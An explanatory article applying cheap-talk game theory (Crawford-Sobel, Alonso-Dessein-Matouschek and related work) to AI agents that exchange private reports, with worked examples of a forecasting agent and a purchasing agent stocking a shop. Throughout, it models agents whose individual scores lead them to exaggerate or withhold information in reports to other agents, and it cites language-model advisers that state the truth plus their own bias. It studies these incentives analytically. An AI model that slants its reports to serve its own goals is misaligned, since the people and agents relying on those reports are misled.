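# Do AI agents' reports to each other stay informative when their goals diverge?

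## Messages, private information and partly shared goals

AI agents are software systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. When several agents share a task, each usually knows things the others do not, and they depend on each other's reports. If they all want the same outcome, none has a reason to mislead the rest. But agents often also have goals of their own, and then a report may serve the sender better than the reader. Economists have long studied how much such reports still reveal, and computer scientists have taken up the question more recently.

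Suppose a shop uses two agents to keep its shelves stocked. A forecasting agent reads the sales data and works out how many crates the shop will need next week. A purchasing agent, which has no access to the data, places the order. The owner scores both agents on how well the week goes, but also deducts points from the forecasting agent for empty shelves and from the purchasing agent for wasted crates. The purchasing agent's total score is highest when it orders exactly what the shop needs, while the forecasting agent's is highest when the order is ten crates more than that. When the forecasting agent reports "50 crates", the purchasing agent has to judge how many the shop actually needs.

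Game theorists call the forecasting agent the *sender* and the purchasing agent the *receiver*. The *state* is what the sender knows and the receiver does not, here the true need. The sender's *bias*, b, is the distance between the action it wants from the receiver and the action that is best for the receiver, here ten crates. The message is a *self-report*, in which an agent states something only it can observe. This can be a fact it has seen, its own situation, or what it intends to do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an AI agent's capability, its goal and its system prompt (the standing instructions it runs under) as examples of what may be private to it.

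Most self-reports between agents are also *cheap talk*, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". The forecasting agent can report "50" as easily as "40", the number does not commit it to anything, and the purchasing agent cannot check it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) applies much the same definition to agents built on language models. But even a selfish sender has some reason to inform the receiver. The message does not directly affect anyone's score, but the receiver's response does, and a misinformed receiver may make a mistake that hurts the sender too.

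An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Whatever the agents' goals, every cheap-talk game has a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are uninformative and the receiver ignores them. If the purchasing agent places the same order whatever it reads, the forecasting agent gains nothing by making its messages informative, and if the messages are unrelated to the need, the purchasing agent loses nothing by ignoring them.

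### True messages and useful messages

If the forecasting agent adds ten to every figure, it reports a need of 40 as "50" and a need of 70 as "80". None of these messages is *truthful*, since the literal content never matches what the sender knows. Yet a purchasing agent that knows the habit subtracts ten and gets the exact need every week. If the forecasting agent instead writes "demand is fine" every week, and any level of demand counts as fine, each message is truthful but the purchasing agent learns nothing from it.

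Messages are *informative* when a receiver who knows how the sender behaves can learn about the state from them. A purchasing agent that knows the forecasting agent adds ten can read "50" as 40, but one that took "50" at face value would order ten crates too many, as the forecasting agent wanted. The forecasting agent may not keep adding ten, because if it notices that the purchasing agent subtracts ten, it gains by adding twenty instead.

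Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, makes the same separation with formal definitions. Each message has an accepted meaning, which is a set of states. The message is true if the set contains the true state, the whole truth if it contains only the true state, and a lie if it doesn't contain the true state. Applying these definitions doesn't require knowing what the sender wanted or what the receiver believed. By contrast, the most widely accepted philosophical definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, requires that the speaker disbelieve the statement and intend someone else to believe it. Sobel's version is much easier to apply to software, whose intentions are hard to establish. He calls a message deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would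 have. A seller's inflated claims are therefore lies but not deceptive if every buyer discounts them, and an honest statement can still deceive its reader.

Sobel also proves that if the messages in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game are swapped around and the receiver adjusts its reading to match, the result is another equilibrium with the same actions in the same states. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job candidate who says "my ability is low" precisely when it is high, to an employer who understands that she means the opposite. So equilibrium reasoning alone can show how much a receiver learns, but not whether the messages are truthful. A shared language pulls real messages towards their usual meaning. As Farrell and Rabin describe it, people start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

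A sender can also withhold information without stating anything false. If the need is 40 and the forecasting agent reports "at least 30", the message is true but incomplete. Economists study this separately in disclosure games, where the penalty for a false claim is so large that senders withhold information only by being silent or vague. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The Rayco Corporation can hire her for either task or as a manager who picks the task herself. Sally earns 3 as manager, 2 if hired for the right task and 1 if hired for the wrong one, while Rayco earns 3, 5 and −2 respectively. Rayco therefore wants to know the right task before hiring her, but Sally would rather not tell. She does tell in one equilibrium, but it requires Rayco to interpret even "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin reject this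 equilibrium as implausible between people who share a language.

Announcements of intended actions need separate treatment from reports of existing facts, because the sender can still change its mind about what it will do. Blume, Lai and Lim, for example, leave intentions out of their survey of laboratory experiments on communicating private information. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the sender wants the receiver to believe it if and only if it is true. An announcement of an intended action can also be self-committing, meaning that the sender has reason to carry it out once the receiver believes it.

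A message can be self-committing without being self-signalling. Suppose two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing because, if the partner believes it and hunts stag, the speaker gets 9 by hunting stag too and only 8 by hunting rabbits. It is not self-signalling because a speaker who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the partner to believe it, since that raises her own payoff from 7 to 8. A sender can therefore announce a plan she never intends to follow, or announce one sincerely and later abandon it.

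### From identical goals to opposed goals

The simplest case of identical goals is a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. The sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. The receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts, with a different act being right in each state. Both players want the receiver to pick the right act. If the states are equally likely and a match pays 1, Garrido-Merchán calculates that both players earn 0.5 on average without a channel and 1 with one, provided the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver picks the act that matches.

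Communication can fail even when agents share the same goals. Either signal can stand for either state, so there are two equally good codes, and agents from two pairs that learned separately may not understand each other. Babbling also remains an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0.5 each, although neither player has anything to hide. With more than two states, there are also intermediate equilibria in which some states share a signal. For an adviser with zero bias who reports on a row of numbers, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, find the same range, from full revelation to babbling with many equilibria in between. An uninformative channel is therefore not, by itself, evidence of conflicting goals.

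At the other extreme, a sender wants the same response whatever the state. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with another example about Sally. Rayco has a demanding job, which suits high ability, and an undemanding one, which suits low ability. If Sally also prefers the job that fits her, she reports her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her. If she wants the demanding job in either case, she claims high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Rayco still thinks the two levels equally likely and gives her the undemanding job every time. A high-ability Sally therefore misses out on the job that suits her, because a low-ability Sally would have made the same claim.

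In this second version, Sally and Rayco still agree completely when her ability is high and conflict only in the other state. That is enough to stop cheap talk altogether, so communication can fail well before goals become fully opposed. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) gives a similar general result for a model of conflict. Because every type of sender, well-meaning or not, prefers a more cooperative receiver, every cheap-talk equilibrium is babbling.

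The shop's agents fall between these extremes. The forecasting agent wants ten crates more than the shop needs, but not a hundred more, so the number it wants still rises and falls with the true need. Farrell and Rabin describe a similar version of Sally, who wants Rayco to think she is somewhat more capable than she is but dreads a job she cannot handle. In such cases, reports can convey rough but not exact information, as long as the bias is not too large. Most agents that share a task but are also scored individually are in this middle region, which is where the value of their reports is in doubt.

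### Three measures, worked by hand

Suppose a small shop needs 0, 1, 2 or 3 crates, each with probability 1/4. The purchasing agent may order any amount, including half crates, and its loss is the square of the gap between order and need. Under babbling, where messages carry no information, its best order is the average need, 1.5 crates. The gaps are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25. The expected loss is the average of these squares, 1.25.

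The share of false reports is the easiest measure: count the states in which the literal content is wrong and weight them by probability. *Normalized mutual information* takes more work. Mutual information is the sum, over all pairs of a state s and a message m, of

p(s, m) × log₂ [ p(s, m) / ( p(s) × p(m) ) ]

and it gives the average number of bits by which the message reduces uncertainty about the state. Dividing by the uncertainty at the start, here 2 bits for four equally likely states, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the sender reports only "0 or 1" or "2 or 3". Four pairs occur, each with probability 1/4, and each message has probability 1/2. The ratio in the brackets is (1/4) / (1/4 × 1/2) = 2, whose logarithm is 1, so the sum comes to 1 bit and the normalized value to 0.5. The *receiver's loss* follows directly. On reading "0 or 1" the purchasing agent orders 0.5, misses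 by half a crate either way, and loses 0.25.

The table applies all three measures to six senders, on the assumption that the receiver knows each sender's habit and orders accordingly.

| Sender | Messages when the need is 0, 1, 2, 3 | False reports | Normalized mutual information | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "0", "1", "2", "3" | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Plus one | "1", "2", "3", "4" | 100% | 1 | 0 |
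| Inflates 2 only | "0", "1", "3", "3" | 25% | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Low or high | "0 or 1", "0 or 1", "2 or 3", "2 or 3" | 0% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Edge or middle | "0 or 3", "1 or 2", "1 or 2", "0 or 3" | 0% | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Vague | "0 to 3" every time | 0% | 0 | 1.25 |

The plus-one sender's reports are all false, but it scores perfectly on the other two measures. The sender that inflates a need of 2 makes false reports a quarter of the time, yet still leaves the purchasing agent better off than the low-or-high sender, whose reports are always true.

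Mutual information and loss also give conflicting results. The low-or-high and edge-or-middle senders both transmit one bit, but the edge-or-middle sender's bit is useless for this decision because the best order is 1.5 whether the need is "0 or 3" or "1 or 2", the same as under babbling. Calvano and colleagues use an example built in this way to argue for a measure based on payoffs. Their measure is the reduction in loss compared with babbling, divided by the babbling loss, which gives 0.8 for low-or-high and 0 for edge-or-middle. The choice of measure depends on what one wants to know. A different receiver, say one that has to warn the owner of unusual weeks, could make good use of "0 or 3", and a measure tied to the size of the order would not reflect that.

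Researchers also have to specify who is reading the messages. A purchasing agent that takes the plus-one sender literally orders one crate too many every week and loses 1, not much better than the 1.25 it loses under babbling. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) met this problem with real language models, which mostly announced the state plus their own bias. These messages were false but revealed the state almost completely. A decoder that read the stated number recovered the state, but one that used only embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, could not recover the number's value and made the same messages look close to babbling. Their version of normalized mutual information compares the state with the action that the decoder infers from the message, so it would give the edge-or-middle sender 0 instead of the table's 0.5.

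Decoding an agent's messages correctly does not show that the other agent uses them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change another agent's behaviour. The researchers trained agents on simple two-player games in which sending messages carried no penalty, and found messages that carried information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other player. To test for positive listening, they propose changing the message while holding everything else fixed, and recording whether the other agent's choice of action changes.

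## How much a biased sender can reveal

A purchasing agent that knows the forecasting agent's bias can still learn something from its reports, up to a limit. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) derives that limit from a game-theoretic model of cheap talk between a sender and a receiver whose goals partly agree. The model covers many kinds of goals, but most later work uses the version with the simplest arithmetic.

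In that version the state, s, is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The sender sees s and sends a message, and the receiver reads it and picks an action, a. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, so its loss is (a − s)². The sender wants the action to be higher than the state by a bias, b, so its loss is (a − s − b)². Both agents know all of this, except that only the sender knows s. If 1 stands for 100 crates, the shop's forecasting agent has a bias of 0.1.

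### Why exact reports unravel

If the receiver believes every number, the sender has a reason to add its bias to the true figure. If the receiver starts subtracting that bias, the sender has a reason to add even more, as with the shop's ten crates, so no fixed correction keeps working.

Changing the meaning of the numbers doesn't help. Suppose each state has its own message, which the receiver can decode. With a bias of 0.12, a sender in state 0.40 wants an action of 0.52, so it can send the message for state 0.52 and the receiver will choose 0.52. With any nonzero bias, however small, a sender in some state gains this way, so full revelation is not an equilibrium.

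This argument relies on states that lie close together. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) gives an example with only three states, 0, 1/2 and 1, in which full revelation is an equilibrium for any bias below 1/4. A sender in state 0 with a bias of 0.2 would like an action of 0.2. Lying would get it 1/2 or 1, which are both further from 0.2 than the 0 it gets by telling the truth. Likewise, if the shop's need always came to a whole number of 25-crate pallets, the forecasting agent, with a bias of ten crates, would have no reason to exaggerate to a purchasing agent that believed it.

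### Why intervals survive

When the states are continuous, coarse messages can play the same role as the pallets. If the receiver distinguishes only a few messages, the sender can't exaggerate by a small amount. It has to choose between prompting an action that is a little too low and one that may be much too high.

Suppose there are two messages, "low" for states below 0.5 and "high" for states above it. The receiver's best action is the middle of each interval, 0.25 or 0.75. When the state is s, a sender with a bias of 0.12 prefers whichever action is nearer to s + 0.12. The halfway point between the actions is 0.5, so the sender says "high" from s = 0.38 upwards, exaggerating states between 0.38 and 0.5. A receiver that notices this will read "low" as 0 to 0.38 and "high" as 0.38 to 1, and lower its actions to 0.19 and 0.69. The halfway point is now 0.44, so the sender switches at 0.32.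 Further rounds move the switching point to 0.29, then 0.275, halving the remaining distance to 0.26 each time.

The adjustment stops when the cutoff between "low" and "high" is 0.26. The receiver then answers "low" with 0.13 and "high" with 0.63. In state 0.20 the sender wants 0.32, which is nearer to 0.13, so it says "low". In state 0.30 it wants 0.42, which is nearer to 0.63, so it says "high". In state 0.26 it wants 0.38, which is halfway between the two answers, so either message suits it equally. Neither agent gains by changing only its own strategy, and the receiver learns whether the state is above or below 0.26.

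Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the states into intervals, a *partition*, and in effect reports only which interval the state is in. This result doesn't require squared losses. As Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) explain in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, the main requirements are that each agent's preferred action rises with the state and that the sender always prefers a higher action than the receiver does. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that partition equilibria exist, but they supplied a correct proof.

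### How long the intervals must be

Call three neighbouring cut points t₀, t₁ and t₂. The receiver's actions for the two intervals between them are the midpoints, (t₀ + t₁)/2 and (t₁ + t₂)/2. A sender just below t₁ chooses the lower message and a sender just above it the higher one, so a sender exactly at t₁ must be indifferent. That happens when its preferred action, t₁ + b, is halfway between the two midpoints:

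t₁ + b = (t₀ + 2t₁ + t₂) / 4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. Low reports are more precise than high ones because the sender has less reason to send a low report falsely.

Since the intervals keep growing, only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. If the first has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), which simplifies to NL + 2bN(N − 1). Setting this equal to 1 gives

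L = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

The first interval must have a positive length, so 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The largest N that meets this condition is

N* = ⌈ −1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For b = 0.04 the expression inside the brackets is about 3.07, so there can be four intervals. The first has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each later one is 0.16 longer than the one before, which gives lengths of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The cuts are at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the receiver's four actions are 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. A sender at the 0.18 cut wants 0.22, which is halfway between 0.095 and 0.345, as it should be.

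For b = 0.12 the expression is about 1.60, so there can be two intervals. The first runs from 0 to (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, the cut that the step-by-step adjustment approached. In the shop example, the bias of 0.1 also allows two intervals, with the cut at 0.3. In equilibrium, the forecasting agent can convey at most whether the shop needs more or fewer than 30 crates. The purchasing agent then orders 65 crates if the report is "more" and 15 if it is "fewer".

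With two intervals, the first has length (1 − 4b)/2, which falls to zero at b = 1/4. For b ≥ 1/4, babbling is the only equilibrium, even though the sender's preferred action still rises with the state. At b = 0.24 there is still an equilibrium with two intervals, but the cut is at 0.02, and the message reduces the receiver's expected loss by only about 6% compared with babbling.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculated the most informative equilibrium for four biases. To express mutual information as a share of the starting uncertainty, they sorted the states into 20 equal bins, because a continuous state has no finite starting uncertainty. The last column of the table follows from the receiver's loss, which is 0.0833 under babbling.

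| Bias | Intervals | Cuts | Normalized mutual information | Receiver's loss | Babbling loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.53 | 0.0033 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.0132 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.22 | 0.0263 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.0352 | 58% |

A sender bias of just 0.01 cuts normalized mutual information almost in half, but the receiver still avoids 96% of the loss it would have if the messages carried no information. At a bias of 0.12, the messages make a single rough distinction, which still removes more than half of that loss.

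### What each side loses

When the receiver knows only that the state is in an interval of length L, its expected squared error is L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L, so the interval contributes L³/12 to the overall loss. At b = 0.12 the intervals have lengths 0.26 and 0.74, so the overall loss is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or 0.0352. Under babbling there is one interval of length 1, so the loss is 1/12, or 0.0833.

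In every equilibrium, the sender's loss is the receiver's loss plus b², here 0.0144. The receiver's action is correct on average within each interval, so the sender cannot raise the average action above the average state. It therefore loses the full b² because of its bias, in addition to the loss from the receiver's errors.

| Outcome at b = 0.12 | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full revelation | 0 | 0.0144 |
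| Two intervals | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |

Before it sees the state, the sender would also prefer full revelation, which would cut its expected loss by 71% compared with the two-interval equilibrium. Both agents would gain if the sender could commit to telling the truth in advance. With cheap talk it can't, because once it sees that the state is 0.40, it wants the receiver to believe 0.52. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that advisers built on language models usually have the same problem, since they write after seeing the information and can't commit themselves to an externally verified rule. A reputation to protect or a penalty for lying could partly substitute for that commitment.

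The receiver would also benefit from binding itself. Suppose the forecasting agent has a bias of 0.12 and the purchasing agent promises to order whatever the forecasting agent requests. Each order would be 0.12 too high, so the purchasing agent's loss would be 0.0144, less than half its loss in the two-interval equilibrium. The forecasting agent would lose nothing. But the purchasing agent would have an incentive to subtract 0.12 from each request, and if the forecasting agent anticipated this, it would start exaggerating again. Much of the loss in equilibrium therefore arises because each agent correctly expects the other to take advantage of any trust.

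### Which equilibrium to expect

Babbling is the case N = 1, where the first interval has length 1 whatever the bias, so it's always available. Each number of intervals from 2 up to N* also has one equilibrium. At b = 0.04, the sender may distinguish two intervals, cut at 0.42; three, cut at 0.173 and 0.507; or the four already described. The receiver's loss is 0.0224 with two intervals, 0.0135 with three and 0.0132 with four, so the fourth interval reduces the loss by only 0.0003.

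Before the sender sees the state, both agents prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. According to Blume and colleagues, Crawford and Sobel favoured it partly for that reason and partly because an efficient outcome stands out. Chen and colleagues find the efficiency argument unconvincing, because senders in different states disagree about which equilibrium is best. For example, with a bias of 0.04, a sender that has seen a state of 0.46 wants an action of 0.5. It gets exactly that under babbling, but only 0.345 in the four-interval equilibrium.

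Economists often choose between equilibria by ruling out implausible responses to messages that nobody sends, but this method doesn't work for cheap talk. The choice of message doesn't directly affect payoffs, so a babbling sender can pick at random from all possible messages, leaving none unsent. Joseph Farrell proposed assuming that some messages always remain unused and that the receiver must take them literally under certain conditions. Chen and colleagues note, however, that in the standard example no equilibrium passes the resulting test when there is more than one.

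Their own condition, *no incentive to separate*, requires that a sender in the lowest state do at least as well in the equilibrium as it would if the receiver knew its state. With b = 0.04, a sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.04. A receiver that knew the state would choose 0, which misses by 0.04. Babbling misses by 0.46, the two-interval equilibrium by 0.17 and the three-interval equilibrium by about 0.047, so all three fail. The four-interval equilibrium misses by 0.035 and passes. In this version of the model, an equilibrium passes exactly when its first interval is no longer than 4b. That is also when there is no room for another interval below it, so only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

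The condition is plausible because senders normally want to seem higher than they are, so the receiver has little reason to doubt a sender that claims to be at the very bottom. Chen and colleagues also support it with slightly altered versions of the game. In one, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver takes every message literally. In another, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. As these changes shrink towards zero, the equilibria approach ones that meet the condition, provided that senders in higher states never send lower messages. Without that restriction the argument can fail, because in a version of the first variant with finitely many states, messages and actions, the equilibria can approach any equilibrium of the original game, whether or not it meets the condition.

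*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) also relies on ordered messages. It restricts the sender to strategies that use higher messages for higher states, and the receiver to strategies that take higher actions after higher messages. Under a standard regularity condition, repeatedly deleting strategies that are never worth using leaves only one equilibrium, and agents that keep adjusting to each other's last strategy converge on it. The restriction is reasonable for agents that report quantities in a shared language.

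Even so, a new pair of agents may well not find this equilibrium at once. Blume and colleagues point out that any equilibrium has a truthful version in which the sender names its interval, but that this isn't an obviously natural way to use the messages. A forecasting agent has no ordinary reason to describe demand as "between 18 and 51 crates", and the purchasing agent has none to expect it. The theory is more definite about how much information an equilibrium can carry than about whether two agents will reach one.

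### When every sender wants the same response

The sender in these examples wants a higher action than the receiver does, but not the highest possible. If it wanted the highest action in every state, its messages would convey nothing, just as Sally's convey nothing when she wants the demanding job whatever her ability.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* proves this result for a case in which a sender and a receiver each choose peace or conflict. The receiver doesn't know whether the sender is normal or bad. A bad sender always chooses conflict. A normal sender gets 1 if both choose peace, a smaller gain g if it attacks a peaceful receiver, 0 if both choose conflict, and a loss of ℓ if it chooses peace and the receiver attacks. Before they act, the sender can send a dovish or a hawkish message, and neither directly reduces its payoff.

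Let q be the probability that a normal receiver chooses peace after a given message. Against such a receiver, a normal sender expects q(1 + ℓ) − ℓ from peace and qg from attacking, and it chooses whichever is higher. A bad sender expects qg. All of these payoffs rise with q. With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, for example, raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 increases a normal sender's expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.6 and a bad sender's from 0.1 to 0.4. If the dovish message made peace more likely, every sender would send it, so it would not distinguish normal senders from bad ones. Every equilibrium is therefore babbling, even though a normal sender and a normal receiver would both be better off if the sender could prove that it was normal.

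This obstacle differs from a bias of 1/4 or more. In the standard model, reducing the bias restores some communication because senders in different states want different actions. In the conflict game, bad senders benefit from a peaceful receiver just as normal ones do, so reducing the gain from attacking doesn't restore communication as long as that gain stays above zero. Whether one AI agent can inform another therefore depends on whether the shared part of their goals makes the sender want different responses in different states, as the joint score does in the shop.

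### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

Both agents in the model know the bias exactly, but an AI agent's goal may be private to it. The effect of a wrong guess depends on whether the receiver guesses too low or too high. Suppose the bias is 0.12 but the receiver thinks it is 0.04, and so responds to four messages with the four actions worked out earlier. A sender that knows this reports the top interval for values above 0.43 instead of 0.51. The receiver loses about 0.022, which is less than the 0.035 it would lose in equilibrium if it knew the true bias. A receiver that overestimates the bias as 0.25 or more ignores the messages and loses 0.083. The limit on the number of intervals holds only in equilibrium, so agents with mistaken beliefs can exceed it.

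The model also has a single quantity to report, whereas agents often report several at once. With two quantities, a report can stay informative however large the bias is. Suppose the shop sells apples and pears, the two needs are independent, and the forecasting agent wants the same number of extra crates of each. It reports only which fruit the shop needs more of. The purchasing agent's best response, on the scale from 0 to 1, is to order 2/3 of that fruit and 1/3 of the other. Naming apples instead of pears moves 1/3 from the pear order to the apple order and changes the forecasting agent's loss by −(2/3) × (need for apples − need for pears). The bias cancels out of this difference, so the forecasting agent ranks the two truthfully even with a bias well above 1/4, where a report on one fruit alone would convey nothing.

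In the model, the sender speaks once and the receiver never replies. Agents that work together may exchange many messages, and the receiver may have information of its own. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* remarks that a second free message, in which the receiver says whether it is ready to cooperate, can make some communication possible where a single message conveys nothing. If the same agents meet again and can check past reports, the sender also has to consider its reputation.

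The last assumption is that the receiver correctly works out what each message implies, given how the sender behaves. Real receivers may take a message at face value or rely on a statistical rule learned from past reports. Hasani Balyani and colleagues consider a receiver that fits such a rule to whatever messages the sender produces. A sender that reveals everything to this receiver loses only b², less than one that follows the equilibrium partition. The sender has no reason to be vague, because the receiver adapts to its whole pattern of reporting, much as if the sender had committed to that pattern in advance. This depends on the receiver continuing to update its rule, because a sender can get around a fixed rule by exaggerating more.

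## How the need to coordinate changes what agents reveal

In Crawford and Sobel's model, one agent has all the private information and the other takes the only action. Agents that work together often each have private information and a decision to make. Suppose the owner opens a second shop and one lorry supplies both. An agent at each shop knows that shop's best delivery time, which may be any time within an hour of noon. The lorry costs more to run the further apart the two deliveries are, and both shops pay the extra cost. The agents can tell each other their best times and book their own deliveries, or they can report to a central agent that books both.

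*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) compares two arrangements for a company with two divisions. In one, the division managers send messages to each other, which are called *horizontal* reports. In the other, they send *vertical* reports to a headquarters that decides for both divisions.

### Two agents, two private states

Agent 1 privately observes its state, s₁, and agent 2 observes s₂. In the example these are the best delivery times, in hours after noon, so each lies between −1 and 1. All values are equally likely, and one state carries no information about the other. If the deliveries arrive at a₁ and a₂, the first shop's loss is

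(a₁ − s₁)² + δ(a₁ − a₂)²

and the second shop's loss has the same form. The first term is the cost of a badly timed delivery. The second is the cost of the gap, and δ is the *need for coordination*.

Agents 1 and 2 each minimize λ times their own shop's loss plus (1 − λ) times the other shop's loss. The *own-goal weight* λ ranges from 1/2, where both shops count equally, to 1, where only the agent's own shop counts. The central agent minimizes the sum of the two losses. Everyone knows λ and δ, messages are cheap talk, and nobody can commit in advance to how they will respond to messages.

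The gap costs both shops the same amount, so each agent counts it in full whatever λ is. They disagree about whose delivery should move. With λ = 0.75, each agent gives a weight of 0.75 to the timing of its own delivery and 0.25 to the timing of the other's. When the cost of the gap is scaled to be the same for the central agent, that agent gives each delivery a weight of 0.5, so its goals are closer to agent 1's than agent 2's are.

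### Why both kinds of report are exaggerated

Suppose λ = 0.75, δ = 0.25, and the best time for the first shop is 12:20. Agent 1 doesn't know the other shop's best time, but expects it to be noon on average.

If agent 1 reports truthfully to a central agent that believes it, the central agent will on average book 12:15 for the first shop and 12:05 for the second. That compromise is too early for agent 1, which cares more about its own delivery than the central agent does. Agent 1 would do best if the central agent believed the first shop's ideal time was 12:22½, which would move its delivery to about 12:17. It doesn't want to exaggerate much further, because the central agent would also move the other delivery, and agent 1 bears part of the resulting loss.

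When the agents book their own deliveries, agent 1 doesn't need to persuade anyone about its own time, but it still has a reason to overstate its state, because it wants agent 2 to book closer to its time. If agent 2 believes the truth, it will on average book 12:04, while agent 1 books 12:16. Agent 2 will book later only if it expects the first shop's delivery to be later. Agent 1 would most like agent 2 to believe that its state is 12:43. This is a much larger exaggeration because agent 2 moves its booking by only one minute for every five minutes it adds to its estimate of agent 1's state.

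For a best time before noon, the same reasoning makes the agent claim an even earlier one. In general, each agent wants the reader to believe that its state is (1 + b) times its true value. Alonso and colleagues derive b for each arrangement:

- vertical reports: b = (2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ)
- horizontal reports: b = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ) / (λ(1 − λ) + δ)

Both are zero when λ = 1/2, since the agents then have the same goal, and both rise with λ. As δ rises, one rises and the other falls.

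When the cost for gaps is high, a central agent books the two deliveries close together and gives less weight to what suits each shop. At δ = 4, it responds to a true report of 12:20 by booking about 12:11 for the first shop and 12:09 for the second, and agent 1 now wants the central agent to believe 12:28. Between peers, a high cost for gaps makes each agent give more weight to the other. At δ = 4, agent 2 responds to a believed report of 12:20 by booking about 12:09 instead of 12:04, and the time agent 1 most wants it to believe moves from 12:43 to 12:31.

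The table gives values for λ = 0.75. The last two columns show the share of each state's variance that remains in the most informative equilibrium after the reader has seen the report. Alonso and colleagues show that this share is b / (3 + 4b).

| Need for coordination, δ | b, vertical | b, horizontal | Variance left, vertical | Variance left, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.14 | 3.6% | 15.1% |
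| 1 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 6.9% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| No upper limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

A greater need for coordination therefore makes horizontal reports more informative and vertical reports less so. Vertical reports remain more informative than horizontal ones for any finite δ, as long as λ is above 1/2, but the difference shrinks towards zero as δ grows. When avoiding a gap is all that matters, peers and a central agent both book the average of the two reported times, so an agent has the same reason to exaggerate to either.

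### Precise near the average, vague at the extremes

Each agent would exaggerate if the reader believed exact figures, so it again reveals only which interval its state is in. In Crawford and Sobel's standard version, each interval is longer than the last by a fixed 4b. Here, an agent exaggerates in proportion to its distance from the average. As a result, going outwards from noon, each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b times the distance from noon to the boundary between them.

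With b = 0.125, this rule puts cuts 30 minutes from noon on both sides, then at 15, 7½ and so on, halving each time. An agent whose best time is 12:30 would like the central agent to believe its best time is 12:33¾. The reports on either side of that cut lead to beliefs of 12:22½ and 12:45. Since 12:33¾ is halfway between them, the agent is indifferent between the two reports.

The number of intervals has no limit, and they become very short close to noon. An agent whose best time is exactly the average has no reason to exaggerate, whereas Crawford and Sobel's sender wants a higher action than the receiver does in every state.

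When an agent's best time is 12:20 and δ = 0.25, a central agent learns that the time is between 12:15 and 12:30, while a peer learns only that it is after about 12:09. At δ = 4 the difference almost disappears, with the central agent learning that the time is after about 12:18 and the peer that it is after about 12:15.

In this model, agents still communicate some information even when their incentive to exaggerate is strongest. An agent that wants a later delivery gains nothing by claiming an earlier one, so its report always reveals at least which side of noon its state is on. Knowing the side alone removes three quarters of the variance. This result depends on the agents finding the most informative equilibrium. Alonso and colleagues assume they do because it gives the lowest combined loss.

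### When the agents should decide for themselves

Better reports don't determine who should make the decisions. Agents that decide for themselves know their own states exactly, so they are better at adapting their actions to local needs. A central agent knows both actions and values both shops equally, so it is better at coordinating the two actions. Alonso and colleagues show that the central agent does not always do better overall, even when coordination matters a great deal.

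If λ is between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.61), decentralized decisions give a lower combined loss at every finite δ above zero. Agents with such similar goals make nearly the right decisions with the information they have. As coordination becomes more important, their reports to each other improve, while the central agent's information gets worse. Decentralized decisions are also better at any λ if δ is small enough, because the fit of each action then matters most, and a central agent loses accuracy on it. Centralization is better only when the agents are fairly selfish and the need for coordination is fairly high. For agents that count only their own results, the formulas imply that centralization becomes better once δ exceeds about 0.2.

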